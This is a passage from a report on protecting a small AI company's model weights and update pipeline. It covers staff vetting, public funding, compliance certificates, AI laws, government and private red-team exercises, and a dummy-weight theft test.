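| Money | Sometimes includes a credit report | Looks for heavy debts, unexplained wealth and foreign assets |
| Foreign ties | Usually nothing | Covers relatives, close contacts, travel and business abroad |
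| Changes after hiring | Nothing unless the employer repeats the check | Automated record checks continue |

The clearance questions about debts and foreign relatives matter most against a state, because an intelligence service can use either to pressure someone. But a clearance can't prove loyalty. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, held one while he sold secrets to Moscow on and off for more than 20 years. Pellwood would still need to limit how much one cleared researcher can copy.

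Pellwood can't apply for clearances on its own. A government agency, or a contractor that already has a clearance, must sponsor the company because it needs Pellwood for classified work. The process goes roughly like this:

1. The sponsor explains to the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) why Pellwood needs access to classified information.
2. DCSA examines Pellwood's owners, directors and foreign investors. If foreigners have too much influence, Pellwood must limit it, for example by keeping an investor's representative away from classified work.
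3. Pellwood's senior manager and the people who run its security and insider-threat programmes get personal clearances.
4. DCSA grants a facility clearance, which covers the company as a whole.
5. Pellwood can then sponsor other employees, but only those who need classified information for their work.

The government pays for the clearance investigations, but Pellwood would lose staff time, because one of its two engineers would probably become the security officer. The process often takes many months. Clearances also wouldn't do much to protect Pellwood's own secrets, since needing access to a commercial training recipe doesn't qualify anyone for a clearance.

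One existing exception lets the government sponsor security clearances for people at critical infrastructure companies so that they can hear classified warnings. This might suit a security manager at a grid operator, but it clears individuals and doesn't vet the rest of the company.

### Proposals for vetting AI staff

Nevo proposes that CISA and DCSA design a screening process for AI staff with access to sensitive systems, and points to nuclear power as a precedent. People who work unescorted in protected areas of US nuclear plants go through identity, employment, credit and criminal checks and a psychological assessment. Supervisors then watch for worrying changes in behaviour. The plant's operator manages the screening under federal rules, whether or not the work is classified. The same arrangement could cover AI staff with access to model weights or training methods.

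Mitch and colleagues suggest giving AI developers more access to the government's existing vetting programmes as part of voluntary cooperation. They expect this cooperation to improve security only in particular areas and at participating companies. Gekker and colleagues also call for vetting adapted to sensitive AI work, although the experts they consulted didn't rank it among the top ten priorities.

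More thorough vetting may require candidates to reveal debts, past drug use or a relative's activities abroad to get an ordinary software job. An employer that sees the answers can misuse them. Even if only the government sees them, they can be stolen, as 21.5 million people's background records were in 2015. A sensible scheme would tell the employer only whether the candidate had passed, and would let rejected candidates appeal.

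Hiring would also become slower, and good candidates may accept another job during the six-month investigation. The delay is a nuisance for a laboratory with 2,000 staff, but only six researchers at Pellwood know its recipe, so one vacancy leaves a sixth of that work undone.

Foreign staff would be affected most. Regular US clearances are only for citizens, and investigators may struggle to check someone's earlier life abroad. If two of Pellwood's six researchers are foreign citizens, a rule copied from the clearance system would remove a third of the team. Both would still know the recipe and might join a competitor, so the rule could itself lead to a leak.

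A private company also can't adopt such a rule on its own. US law generally bars employers from rejecting citizens, refugees and many permanent residents because of their citizenship status, unless a law or government contract requires it. The law also limits employers' use of medical questions and lie-detector tests. Nevo therefore expects a new scheme to need changes to employment law. Pellwood should keep to ordinary checks for everyone and extra scrutiny for the few people with access to the weights, whatever their nationality.

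### The case for public money

The argument for public funding starts with cost, which rises with each security level, from a few million dollars a year for SL3's security staff to the tens of billions that Nevo estimates for full-scale SL5 data centres.

Much of the benefit of this security goes to people outside the company. Nevo points out that if a foreign intelligence service hides a back door in a company's AI for use in a future war, the company loses no profit in peacetime. The company therefore has little reason to pay to prevent this.

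Suppose a new control would cost Pellwood $2 million a year and reduce the annual chance of an attack on the electricity grid through its software by two percentage points. An attack would cost Pellwood $30 million and everyone else $500 million. (All these figures are invented.)

- Pellwood's own benefit is 0.02 × $30 million = $600,000 a year, so it would lose $1.4 million by paying for the control.
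- The benefit to everyone, including Pellwood, is 0.02 × $530 million = $10.6 million a year, more than five times the cost.

A subsidy of just over $1.4 million a year would therefore make the control worthwhile for Pellwood and leave the public much better off.

Competition makes the gap worse, because a company that spends heavily on security has less money for research than rivals that don't. Nevo cites the published safety policies of two leading developers as evidence that companies underinvest. Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and OpenAI made no concrete security commitments for models with comparable dangers. Both policies date from 2025, and they are better evidence of what the companies were willing to guarantee than of what they spent, because a company may do more than it promises in public.

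The argument for public money also doesn't cover everything a company owns. If a rival steals an ordinary product's source code, the developer bears most of the loss and has good reason to pay for protection. Pellwood has a strong case for public money to protect the build server that sends updates to the grid operators, but a weak one for its other research methods.

### Secure sites, co-funding and purchase guarantees

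The most ambitious proposal is for the government to own secure data centres. Nevo would start with small pilot sites that run finished models but don't train large new ones. The government and industry would then build full-scale sites, which the government would own and a public-private partnership would run, as at the Energy Department's national laboratories. Only people who had been vetted and were needed to run a site could enter it.

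Under co-funding, the facilities would stay privately owned and the government would pay part of the cost of agreed measures. Gekker and colleagues ranked partnerships for joint investment sixth in importance. Three of them work at Irregular, which could gain business from such partnerships. Co-funding works best for expenses that an auditor can verify, such as the cost of a secure server room. It is harder to apply to salaries, because a company could relabel existing staff as security staff to collect the subsidy.

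A purchase guarantee is a promise to buy something that doesn't exist yet. For example, the government could promise to buy 2,000 secure weight modules at $150,000 each from the first manufacturer whose design survives independent attacks. The $300 million order would give chipmakers a reason to begin the work, and taxpayers would pay nothing if every design failed. The main difficulty is writing the test. If it is too easy, the government has to buy modules that a foreign intelligence service can break into.

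### Objections to government help

Many taxpayers would object to paying for a private company's security, especially if its founders are billionaires. The government could instead require companies to pay for their own protection, as it requires factories to control their pollution. This works well when a company can afford the measure and inspectors can check it, but less well for shared hardware that no single company could develop. Such a requirement could also push a small company out of the market. Public money is easier to justify for research that everyone can use than for measures that a profitable company would have bought anyway.

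Companies may also lose some independence. In December 2026, the NSA denied that it was slowing down technology, after reports that AI laboratories had paused their cryptography research under pressure from the agency (The Straits Times, *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms*, 2026). But the NSA didn't say whether it had asked the companies to pause or narrow their research (DiMolfetta, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*, 2026).

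Nothing in these accounts shows that NSA made its protection conditional on a pause. Still, a company that relies on an agency for protection will find it harder to refuse the agency's other requests. Pellwood can reduce this risk by using government services it could replace within a week, such as the DNS filter, and by not running its only copy of a model at a government site.

Government help can expose trade secrets too. The June executive order invited developers of advanced models to submit them for voluntary review before release. The Congressional Research Service notes that participants may face probing questions about their models' design and training data, and that collecting the answers in federal systems could attract attackers. The reported Chinese breaches of sensitive US networks in December are a reason to take that risk seriously. A DNS filter or an outside scan requires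 far less disclosure. Pellwood shouldn't give any agency its training recipe in exchange for general advice.

Public money could also strengthen the largest laboratories. If the government paid half of every company's security costs, a laboratory that spent $200 million would receive $100 million and Pellwood would receive $1.5 million. A cap of $1 million per company would still cover a third of Pellwood's security budget but only 0.5% of the laboratory's. The cap would make sense if the aim were to help small companies, but protecting the most dangerous models would require giving most of the money to the companies that hold them.

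### What the proposals offer small companies

Small companies would gain most from government spending that they don't have to apply for. Nevo wants the government to license or release some of its tamper-resistance technology and fund the use of that technology in commercial chips. If that worked, Pellwood would get better protection the next time it rented accelerators, without hiring anyone to write a grant application.

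Nevo suggests using the pilot sites as emergency storage for models that turn out to be critical only after training. If Pellwood's unreleased model proved unusually good at finding flaws in industrial control systems, Pellwood could move it to a pilot site instead of deleting it. The 140-gigabyte file would fit on one encrypted drive. Pellwood would have to erase every other copy, and its researchers would need permission to use the model. The site would also need a rule for admitting small companies, which the proposal doesn't provide.

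Direct help for small companies could cost much less than a secure-site programme. A $25,000 voucher for each of 1,000 small AI companies would cost $25 million, or 0.25% of a $10 billion programme. At the prices Pellwood found, each voucher would pay for a ten-day search for hidden intruders.

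## Using compliance regimes

A grid operator that wants to buy Pellwood's software can't easily judge the work of two security engineers it has never met, so it may ask for a certificate instead. Certificates come from compliance regimes, which combine security requirements with ways to check and enforce them. Companies join some regimes by choice and others to win a contract, and a few regimes are legally binding. Most protect against criminals and carelessness, and very few against foreign intelligence services.

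### What a certificate does for a small company

Compliance requirements give a small company an ordered list of tasks, such as reviewing who has access, installing updates, keeping logs and rehearsing for a break-in. Without the list, two busy engineers may overlook any task whose neglect has never caused them trouble. A company can also get such a list without paying for an audit. *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026) matches safeguards to each phase of an AI system's life and follows established standards, though it is not meant to replace compliance frameworks.

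Outside checks matter because companies overrate their own security. Mitch and colleagues describe how the US Defense Department at first let its contractors vouch for their own security. Auditors who examined a sample of these contractors in 2019 found missing multifactor authentication and poor protection of sensitive files. Health regulators found similar problems when they stopped relying on self-assessments and audited a sample of health-care organisations.

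A certificate also helps with sales. If each of Pellwood's 40 customers sends a security questionnaire that takes ten hours to answer, the engineers lose 400 hours a year, a ninth of their working time. An audit report that answers half the questions saves 200 of those hours. Some customers won't buy without a report. National standards require US grid operators, for example, to manage the risks from their suppliers, and an outside report is easy for them to request.

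### The main schemes compared

American software buyers most often ask for a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion of a company's controls. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type 2 report covers how well they worked over several months, so it is much better evidence. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing security risks. A company following it decides which risks matter and which of 93 listed controls apply, and must justify any it leaves out.

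FedRAMP covers cloud services for US government agencies, and the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) covers the Defense Department's suppliers. The prices below for SOC 2, ISO 27001 and FedRAMP are assumptions, because auditors set their own fees.

| Scheme | What the assessor examines | Assessor | Period | Cost to a small company | Attacker in view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2, Type 2 | Controls the company has chosen to meet general criteria | Accounting firm | Usually 3 to 12 months | $50,000 a year | None in particular |
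| ISO 27001 | How the company manages risk, and the controls it selected | Certification body | Three years, with yearly visits | $40,000 in the first year | Whoever the company's own risk assessment names |
| FedRAMP | One cloud service | Accredited assessor, then the government | Continuous, with yearly assessments | $500,000 or more | None in particular |
| CMMC Level 2 | 110 requirements for systems that hold sensitive unclassified information | Accredited assessor | Three years, with yearly statements | $104,670 over three years, plus the controls | None in particular |
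| CMMC Level 3 | 24 further requirements | Defense Department | Three years, with yearly statements | $2.7 million, then $490,000 a year | Advanced, persistent attackers |

FedRAMP bases its low, moderate and high levels on how much damage a breach would do. The high level requires more controls than the low level, but assessors still don't check whether those controls would stop an OC4 operation.

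Pellwood should start with a SOC 2 Type 2 report, because its customers are businesses and SOC 2 lets it choose its own controls. ISO 27001 makes sense if the company starts selling in Europe. It has no reason to seek FedRAMP approval until a federal agency wants the product.

### The official price of going beyond the basics

The best public estimates of what certification costs a small company are in the Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024). A later Department of Defense (2025) rule, which brought the scheme into contracts, took effect on November 10, 2025. For a small company that needs an outside assessment at Level 2, the costs are:

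| Item | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Preparation by a director and a consultant | $20,699 |
| Their time during the assessment | $45,509 |
| The assessors, for 120 hours | $31,234 |
| Reporting the results | $2,851 |
| A signed statement of compliance | $1,459 |
| Total | $101,752 |

Two more yearly statements bring the three-year cost to $104,670. The assessors' fees are less than a third of that, so a company that compares only their quotes will budget far too little. Some contracts allow a self-assessment at Level 2, which costs $37,196 over three years.

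These figures exclude the cost of meeting the 110 requirements. The Department of Defense left it out because its contractors have had to meet them since the end of 2017. That is reasonable for existing suppliers, but it makes the figures of little use to Pellwood, which would be starting from nothing. The assessment alone would cost five times as much as the $20,000 contract for warship manuals that would make Pellwood a defence supplier.

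A company can reduce the work of compliance by keeping its sensitive files in an enclave, a separate part of its network, so that assessors examine only that part. Small businesses asked the Department for instructions on building an enclave, but it refused, saying that the right design depends on the company.

Level 3 is a better guide to the cost of defending against capable attackers. Its 24 extra requirements come from a US government publication on defending against advanced persistent threats, meaning skilled attackers who keep trying for a long time. A small company would spend an estimated $2.7 million to implement them and $490,000 a year to maintain them. Government assessors don't charge for their work.

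Over three years, including the Level 2 assessment, the total is:

$2,700,000 + 3 × $490,000 + $12,802 + $104,670 = $4,287,472

That is about $1.43 million a year, or 48% of Pellwood's security budget, again excluding the 110 basic requirements. The estimate may also be too low. Level 3 requires a 24-hour security operations centre, although staff may be remote or on call, and $490,000 would pay for fewer than three full-time analysts. The 24-person team in RAND's SL3 guideline would cost about nine times that. The Level 3 estimate is therefore a minimum cost for going beyond the basic requirements, and a company that spends this much still can't assume it would stop a state-level attacker.

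### Measures with no detailed standard

Most compliance regimes predate the problem of stolen model weights. RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights recommends 126 measures across security levels SL2, SL3 and SL4. Mitch and colleagues compared each measure with five existing frameworks: the US government's main catalogue of security controls, ISO 27002 (which explains the controls in ISO 27001), CISA's performance goals, NSA's guidance on deploying AI, and the payment card industry's standard. Several measures had no detailed standard in any of the five.

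| Measure | What Pellwood would do |
|---|---|
| Weight-interaction monitoring | Raise an alarm when a program uses the weights in an unusual way |
| Attempted weight theft as a test | Have software, and sometimes people, try to copy the weights out |
| Continuous compromise assessment | Keep searching every device with access for signs of an intruder |
| High-quality decoys | Plant false weights that most staff can't distinguish from real ones |
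| Investor vetting | Check who stands behind anyone with influence over the company |
| Four independent layers of security | Keep the weights safe even if three of the layers fail |

The comparison shows that a company could pass every audit in the previous table without testing whether someone can steal its model. It doesn't show what share of the 126 measures lacks a standard, because the published version lists only the most critical gaps.

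Pellwood can partly fix this itself. Because a company writes its own controls for SOC 2, Pellwood could include one such as "Twice a year, an engineer tries to copy 1 gigabyte from the weights cluster, and the monitoring provider must notice within an hour." The auditor would check that the tests took place and read the results. This costs almost nothing extra and makes it harder for the founders to cancel the test when a release is late.

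Proper standards would be better, since few auditors know what a good result looks like. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked AI security standards seventh for cost-effectiveness and methods for auditing AI companies seventh for importance. The paper suggests spelling out the technical controls that each level from SL3 to SL5 requires and how a company can verify them. It proposes measurable rules, such as a maximum time to detect an intruder, because no matter what a company does, it can claim to "adequately protect" its weights.

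### Whether certified companies have fewer breaches

Nobody has good evidence that certification keeps out spies. Mitch and colleagues studied compliance regimes in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, but couldn't determine which approach produced the best security because so little data on companies' actual security is public.

The evidence on ordinary attacks is more encouraging. Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme requires five basic controls, including prompt updates and limits on administrator accounts. According to the British government, organisations with these controls make 92% fewer cyber insurance claims. Some of that difference is probably because careful companies, which would have made fewer claims anyway, are more likely to seek certification. Insurance claims also leave out thefts that the victim never noticed, the kind a competent intelligence service prefers.

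Results also depend on whether a company is serious about security. *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (Angst, Block and colleagues, 2017) studied breaches at US hospitals and found that security technology was more effective in hospitals that had built it into their daily work than in those that had adopted it mainly for appearances.

Certification hasn't stopped states from breaking into the largest companies. In 2023 a hacking group linked to China read the email of senior US officials in Microsoft's cloud, which had FedRAMP authorisation. A US government review board later concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the break-in. A buyer shouldn't treat FedRAMP authorisation as protection against an OC4 operation, though one case can't show that it is useless, and the cloud might have been easier to enter without it.

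A certificate from an ordinary compliance scheme is therefore reasonable evidence of defence against OC1 and OC2 attackers, and some evidence of defence against the criminal gangs in OC3. Pellwood would be wrong to present a SOC 2 report to its grid customers as proof that a foreign government can't attack them through Pellwood's updates.

### Checklists, narrow scope and weak auditors

Companies that must meet a list of security requirements tend to focus on the list. A security expert told Mitch and colleagues that organisations can treat compliance as a box-ticking exercise and assume they are secure once they have finished. Suppose a rule requires Pellwood to install updates within 30 days. Pellwood complies if it installs an update on day 29, even if attackers began using the flaw it fixes on day three. Requirements also go out of date. The Department of Homeland Security went more than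 ten years without updating its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants.

A narrow scope is harder for customers to notice. The company decides which systems a SOC 2 report covers, so Pellwood could truthfully advertise a clean report that covered its search product but left out the weights cluster and the build server. Large developers can benefit from the same gap. Federal agencies use OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through approved cloud services, and Mitch and colleagues point out that this allows the developers to supply agencies without applying the full set of controls to the systems on which they build the models. A customer should read the report's description of the system before the auditor's opinion.

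Some auditors and tools are also poor. The payment card industry requires automated scans for known flaws, but independent tests found that some approved scanners missed them, so companies with serious weaknesses got certificates. Auditors have a reason to be lenient, because the company they examine pays them and can hire someone else next year.

Software that collects evidence for auditors has made certification faster but has also raised new doubts about it. In March 2026 an anonymous post on Substack accused Delve, a start-up that sells such software, of supplying customers with fabricated evidence and steering them to auditors who approved reports without real checks. TechCrunch reported that Delve called the post misleading. Delve said that it provides software and templates, that independent, licensed auditors issue the final reports, and that customers can choose their own auditor.

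An anonymous accusation isn't proof, and templates are normal in this business. But Delve's reply leaves the auditor's independence as the only safeguard, and a customer who accepts the auditor the software company recommends knows little about how independent that auditor is. Pellwood should find its own auditor, confirm the firm's licence, and insist that the auditor choose which records to sample. If the first report lists no problems, the founders should ask how many records the auditor checked.

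### What AI law requires of small developers

Most AI-specific security duties depend on the computing power used in training, which lawmakers measure in operations. A common rule of thumb is six operations for each weight and each token of training text. If Pellwood trained its 70-billion-weight model on 2 trillion tokens, the total would be:

6 × 70 billion × 2 trillion = 8.4 × 10²³ operations

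| Law | Models covered | Company size | Main security duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | Presumed to start above 10²⁵ operations | Any, with allowances for small firms | Protect the model adequately |
| California's SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ operations | Full duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish how the company secures unreleased weights |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Above 10²⁶ operations | Same revenue threshold | Publish and follow a similar safety framework |

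Pellwood's training run was about a twelfth of the European threshold and less than a hundredth of the American ones. Reaching the American thresholds of 10²⁶ operations would cost around $140 million, assuming accelerators that cost $2 an hour and each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so very few small companies will do it by accident. At the same rates, Pellwood's run would cost about $1.2 million.

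The EU published its code of practice in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but it gives developers a recognised way to show that they are complying with the AI Act. The security section requires developers to state which attackers they intend to stop, including at least non-state outsiders and company insiders. They then adopt the code's measures or others that achieve the same goals. Small companies can comply in simpler ways and ask the EU's AI Office for support. The code also exempts any model less capable than one whose weights anybody can download.

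SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework describing how they protect unreleased weights, but it sets no minimum level of security, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). These developers may redact details that would help an attacker. A frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue doesn't have to publish a framework, but it must publish basic facts about each new model, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

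Theft of a frontier model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. A developer that discovered a foreign agency had copied its best model might therefore have nothing to report under this part of the law.

New York's law now closely resembles California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, though she complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", and she signed the agreed amendments in March 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The amendments cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*). They also let the state's financial regulator write further rules, so the duties may become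 more detailed.

For now, Pellwood's security obligations come mainly from its contracts and from general laws on privacy and honest advertising, though that could change. California's legislature wrote SB 53 to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but it noted that their models may one day pose catastrophic risks and require new legislation. The state will review the law's definitions every year from 2027.

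### Outside auditors under the White House accord

Six large companies have agreed to outside audits that no law required. The White House said on December 3, 2026, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by December 31, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The agreement implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed with President Trump in September.

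The companies have to hire auditors by the end of December, but the minimum standards for internal controls aren't due until January 31, 2027. At first the auditors may have to judge each company against its own promises, which vary between companies. A company can also drop a voluntary commitment more easily than it can stop complying with a law, though dropping one publicly would be embarrassing.

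Pellwood isn't part of the accord but could still be affected by it. If the standards are public and specific, its engineers can use them as a free checklist. But the few auditors who understand AI security may be busy with six very rich clients for most of 2027 and raise their prices for everyone else.

### RAND's four governance options

Mitch and colleagues set out four ways to get AI developers to adopt stronger security. The ratings are their own judgements, based on other industries and 17 interviews.

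| Option | Who takes part | Security | Likely compliance | Burden on companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory government standards | Every developer of high-risk models | High | High | High |
| Approval for federal use | Developers that sell to federal agencies | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry group | Volunteers | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low to moderate |
| Self-regulation with government help | Any developer that wants the help | Low | Low | None |

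Only mandatory standards could require every high-risk developer to defend against state-level attackers. Congress would have to pass a law to create them, and a new institute would inspect companies, run penetration tests and impose fines. Government staff might struggle to keep up with the technology, and companies that resented the rules might do only the minimum.

Approval for federal use would work like FedRAMP, and the government could introduce it faster through its purchasing rules. The government couldn't demand too much, though, because developers can choose not to sell to it. An industry group would have more expertise and might win more genuine cooperation, but it would be tempted to set easy rules to attract members. It would also have to be willing to name members that failed to comply.

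Under the last option, each company chooses its own security and accepts government help where it wants it. Pellwood does roughly this now. This option costs nothing extra, but the grid operators have to find out for themselves whether Pellwood's security is good.

The choice between voluntary schemes and mandatory inspections depends mostly on how dangerous the models are. Voluntary schemes leave out the developers who care least about security, which is a serious problem if a stolen model could contribute to a catastrophe. Mandatory inspections are hard to justify if a theft would mainly reduce the developer's own profits.

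### Whether strict rules shut out small firms

Many small businesses, especially start-ups with fewer than 50 employees, say that the security rules for defence work keep them out of the market. The costs don't shrink in proportion to the company. A Level 2 assessment averages about $35,000 a year, which is 1% of Pellwood's security budget but might be the entire security budget of a company with five people. Small firms told the Department of Defense that they would have to pay before earning anything from a contract. The Small Business Administration's advocacy office relayed concerns that small companies would be the last to get certificates if assessors were scarce. The Department expected outside assessors to carry out only 135 Level 2 assessments in the first year, rising to 4,452 in the fourth.

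The Department replied that sensitive information keeps its value when it moves to a smaller company, and that a business unable to protect it shouldn't receive it. But companies that score at least 80% can get a conditional pass and 180 days to fix certain gaps, although small firms had asked for a year. The Department also phased in the requirements over three years, partly to limit the cost to small companies (Friedman, 2025, *DOD considers costs for small businesses to comply with CMMC AQ requirements*).

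The Department is right that sensitive information needs protection even at the smallest supplier, because a spy who wants a warship's manuals will take them from any company that has them. But this argument applies only to companies that hold something dangerous, so it doesn't justify giving every AI start-up the same duties as OpenAI.

Mitch and colleagues suggest tiers to deal with this. In their illustration of mandatory standards, developers of models above 10²⁶ operations would have to defend against states and accept government penetration tests. Those between 10²³ and 10²⁶ would meet baseline standards and have a yearly audit, while those below 10²³ would register their models and certify themselves. Fines would also be capped, for example at 2% of revenue, so if Pellwood earned $15 million a year, it could owe at most $300,000.

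The tiers would spare small companies much of the inspection but not much of the security work. Even the lowest group would have to meet the baseline, and Pellwood's model, at 8.4 × 10²³ operations, would fall into the middle group. Mitch and colleagues say that the baseline could roughly match SL3, which even OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly hadn't fully reached in December 2026. Many small companies would therefore have to close or break the rules. A baseline closer to SL2 would be realistic for the lower groups.

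Computing power is also a rough measure of danger. Regulators like it because it is easy to check and hard to hide, but a modest model trained to find flaws in industrial control systems could do more harm than a much larger one that writes advertisements. The measure also leaves out everything a company holds besides its model, such as Pellwood's build server, which would be just as dangerous if Pellwood had never trained a model.

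Tiers based on possible damage, like FedRAMP's levels, would fit small companies better. Pellwood would face strict checks on its build server and light ones on its other research methods. A five-person start-up with a similar product would face only the light checks until it signed a contract with a power company.

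## Testing the defences and preparing for a breach

A test attack is the best way to find out whether Pellwood's monitoring provider would notice a thief. Pellwood also needs a written plan for a real break-in, because there will be no time in the first hours to work out who is in charge.

### Four kinds of test

| Test | What happens | What the company learns |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability scan | Software compares the company's systems with a list of known flaws | Which updates and settings it has missed |
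| Penetration test | Specialists spend days or weeks trying to break into one agreed system | Which flaws an attacker could really use |
| Red team | Testers pursue a goal, such as copying the weights, usually without warning the defenders | Whether anybody notices and reacts |
| Purple team | Attackers try one technique at a time while the defenders watch, then both sides fix what the alarms missed | Why the alarms missed it |

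Pellwood should run scans every week, since they are cheap and automatic. It should also buy one penetration test a year covering the build server and the interface to the weights. After that, the best use of its money is a purple-team exercise with the monitoring provider, because two engineers learn more from watching an attack with the attacker beside them than from reading about it two months later.

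A full red team can wait. At the British day rate for testing AI systems, two testers working for ten weeks would cost about $208,000, which is half the price of Pellwood's whole package of outside services. They would probably also find more problems than two engineers could fix in a year.

Gekker and colleagues write that commercial red teams can generally imitate OC3 attackers and some OC4 ones, but none can fully imitate OC5 attackers. For the hardest tests, they suggest giving testers insider logins and network access to stand in for the secret tools a state would have. Pellwood can do this cheaply by giving its testers a researcher's login on the first day, which also saves the weeks they would have spent getting in.

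### CISA's eight-month exercise

Private red-team engagements typically last two to three months, according to Mitch and colleagues, who looked at several providers' websites. In 2023 CISA spent about eight months testing a large civilian agency of the US government. Its red team imitated a state attacker for the first five months without warning the agency's security staff, then worked openly with them for the last three.

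The team got in through a web server that the agency had left unpatched for three months. The team told a few trusted contacts about the flaw, but the agency still took more than two weeks to install the update. The team separately entered the agency's Windows network by phishing an employee. There it found a former employee's file of passwords. Two of the passwords were for powerful accounts and had not been changed in over eight years. The team eventually controlled the whole Windows network and used the agency's connections to reach other government organisations.

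After five months, the security staff still didn't appear to be investigating. A bug in one of the team's tools had sent out 8 gigabytes in one afternoon, and nobody had treated the traffic as unusual. At that rate, Pellwood's entire compressed model could be copied out in five afternoons.

The agency's tools caught some of the attack. They quarantined the original phishing software, for example, but staff didn't always review such alerts. System administrators also spent weeks looking into strange traffic without telling the security operations centre. The red team saw them searching and moved its software elsewhere.

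By the fifth month of the exercise, the agency had lost the records of how parts of the attack began, because it kept many logs for only 60 to 90 days. A two-month test might have missed this problem.

The red team's target was one large agency with old equipment, and Pellwood has far fewer places for an intruder to hide. But the red team deliberately left the logs intact, which a foreign intelligence service might not do.

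### The same attack on two organisations

In August 2026 CISA published the results of simultaneous tests on a government services organisation and a water utility. The red team used similar methods and gained full control of both networks, but only the utility noticed.

The utility isolated three phished computers within 2, 10 and 20 minutes, according to WaterISAC's *CISA's Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026). The testers then had to continue from an assumed foothold inside the network, so their later success doesn't mean the quick response was useless. WaterISAC, which serves water utilities, credits the response to knowing what normal activity looked like and letting staff act, rather than to a bigger budget, which is encouraging for a company with two engineers.

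The other organisation received thousands of false alarms, many ranked as more serious than the alerts from the testers' attack. Its analysts looked at the alerts from the attack, couldn't tell who owned the affected system, and closed them as false positives (Paganini, 2026, *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs*). They had no written procedure for passing a problem on, so they waited when they were unsure. The testers read the analysts' email to check that nobody had noticed them.

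### Who can get a government red team

Government red teams can use classified intelligence to imitate a particular country's methods. They also run longer campaigns than most private firms and have experience with isolated networks like those at the highest security levels. According to Mitch and colleagues, the NSA can test military suppliers, and CISA offers free red teams to public and private organisations. The military's own teams mainly test military systems.

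A company has to ask CISA for a test. A critical infrastructure organisation requested the one described in CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*. Pellwood could apply, but the two grid operators that receive its updates have a stronger claim, and they could ask CISA to include the delivery route for those updates in the test.

CISA's red teams have probably lost capacity since early 2025. A contractor quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Administration Shakes Up CISA with Staff and Funding Cuts* said that the government had cut his entire red team and its support staff, more than 100 people, and then a second team. CISA replied that it had ended contracts but hadn't laid off its own red team, and that the team's work continued without interruption. Both accounts can be true because contractors aren't CISA employees.

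CISA as a whole has since lost nearly 1,000 employees, almost a third of its workforce (Greig, 2026, *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*). In a November 2025 memo obtained by Cybersecurity Dive, its acting director put the vacancy rate at about 40% across key mission areas. By September 2026 CISA had about 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance and was giving priority to operational teams and regional staff (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). It was still publishing red-team results, but none of this shows how long a new applicant would wait. Pellwood should apply, but plan as if CISA will turn it down.

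CISA has also stopped its regional staff from carrying out six free assessments, including one of how well an organisation detects and contains intrusions. Cybersecurity Dive reports that older versions of the agency's open-source assessment tool still contain the questions. Pellwood's engineers could download an older version and answer the questions in an afternoon, but they would have no adviser to interpret the results.

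### The dummy-weight test

The most useful test for a small AI company is to have testers try to steal a worthless file. Pellwood's engineers fill a 35-gigabyte file with random numbers, give it a believable name and put it on a spare machine set up exactly like the weights cluster. The spare machine must have no connection to the real weights, and the engineers should check this themselves before the testers log in.

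The testers get a researcher's login and try to move the file to a storage account outside Pellwood. Only one founder and one engineer know about the test. The monitoring provider doesn't. The engineer records three times:

- **Entry** runs from the start of the test until the testers open the file.
- **Detection** runs from the first data leaving until a person recognises a theft. An alert that nobody reads doesn't count.
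- **Containment** runs from that moment until the data stops leaving.

The share of the model that a thief would have taken is

share = *r* × (*d* + *c*) ÷ *S*

where *r* is the speed at which data leaves, *d* the detection time, *c* the containment time and *S* the size of the file. Suppose detection takes three hours and containment two:

| Permitted rate | Data lost in five hours | Share of the model |
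|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 35 GB, in under five minutes | All of it |
| 1 megabyte per second | 18 GB | 51% |
| 100 kilobytes per second | 1.8 GB | 5% |
| 10 kilobytes per second | 180 MB | 0.5% |

Pellwood would have to react within five minutes if outbound data were unlimited, and no provider can promise that. Limiting outbound data to 10 kilobytes per second makes a five-hour response fast enough.

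A patient thief would try to copy data too slowly to trigger the alarm, so the testers should also leave a program running that copies out 350 megabytes a day. That rate is below the strictest limit in the table and would copy the whole file in 100 days. If nobody has noticed after a month, Pellwood needs an alarm that adds up outgoing data over weeks as well as minutes.

Two testers could do the active part in three days, using six of the fifteen specialist days Pellwood has budgeted. Passing the test would show that the alarm, the phone call and the shutdown work against this method, but not that they would stop a state with its own secret tools.

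Testing improves security only if someone fixes the flaws it finds. Gekker and colleagues give example deadlines of two weeks for urgent flaws and four weeks for high-priority ones, followed by a retest. Pellwood should include the retest in the original contract, because the founders may not want to pay for one later.

### The breach plan

The plan should fit on two printed pages and begin with who may do what.

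| Action | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Disconnect a laptop | The monitoring provider, without asking |
| Cut outbound traffic from the weights cluster | Either engineer, without asking |
| Stop signing updates for the grid operators | Either engineer, without asking |
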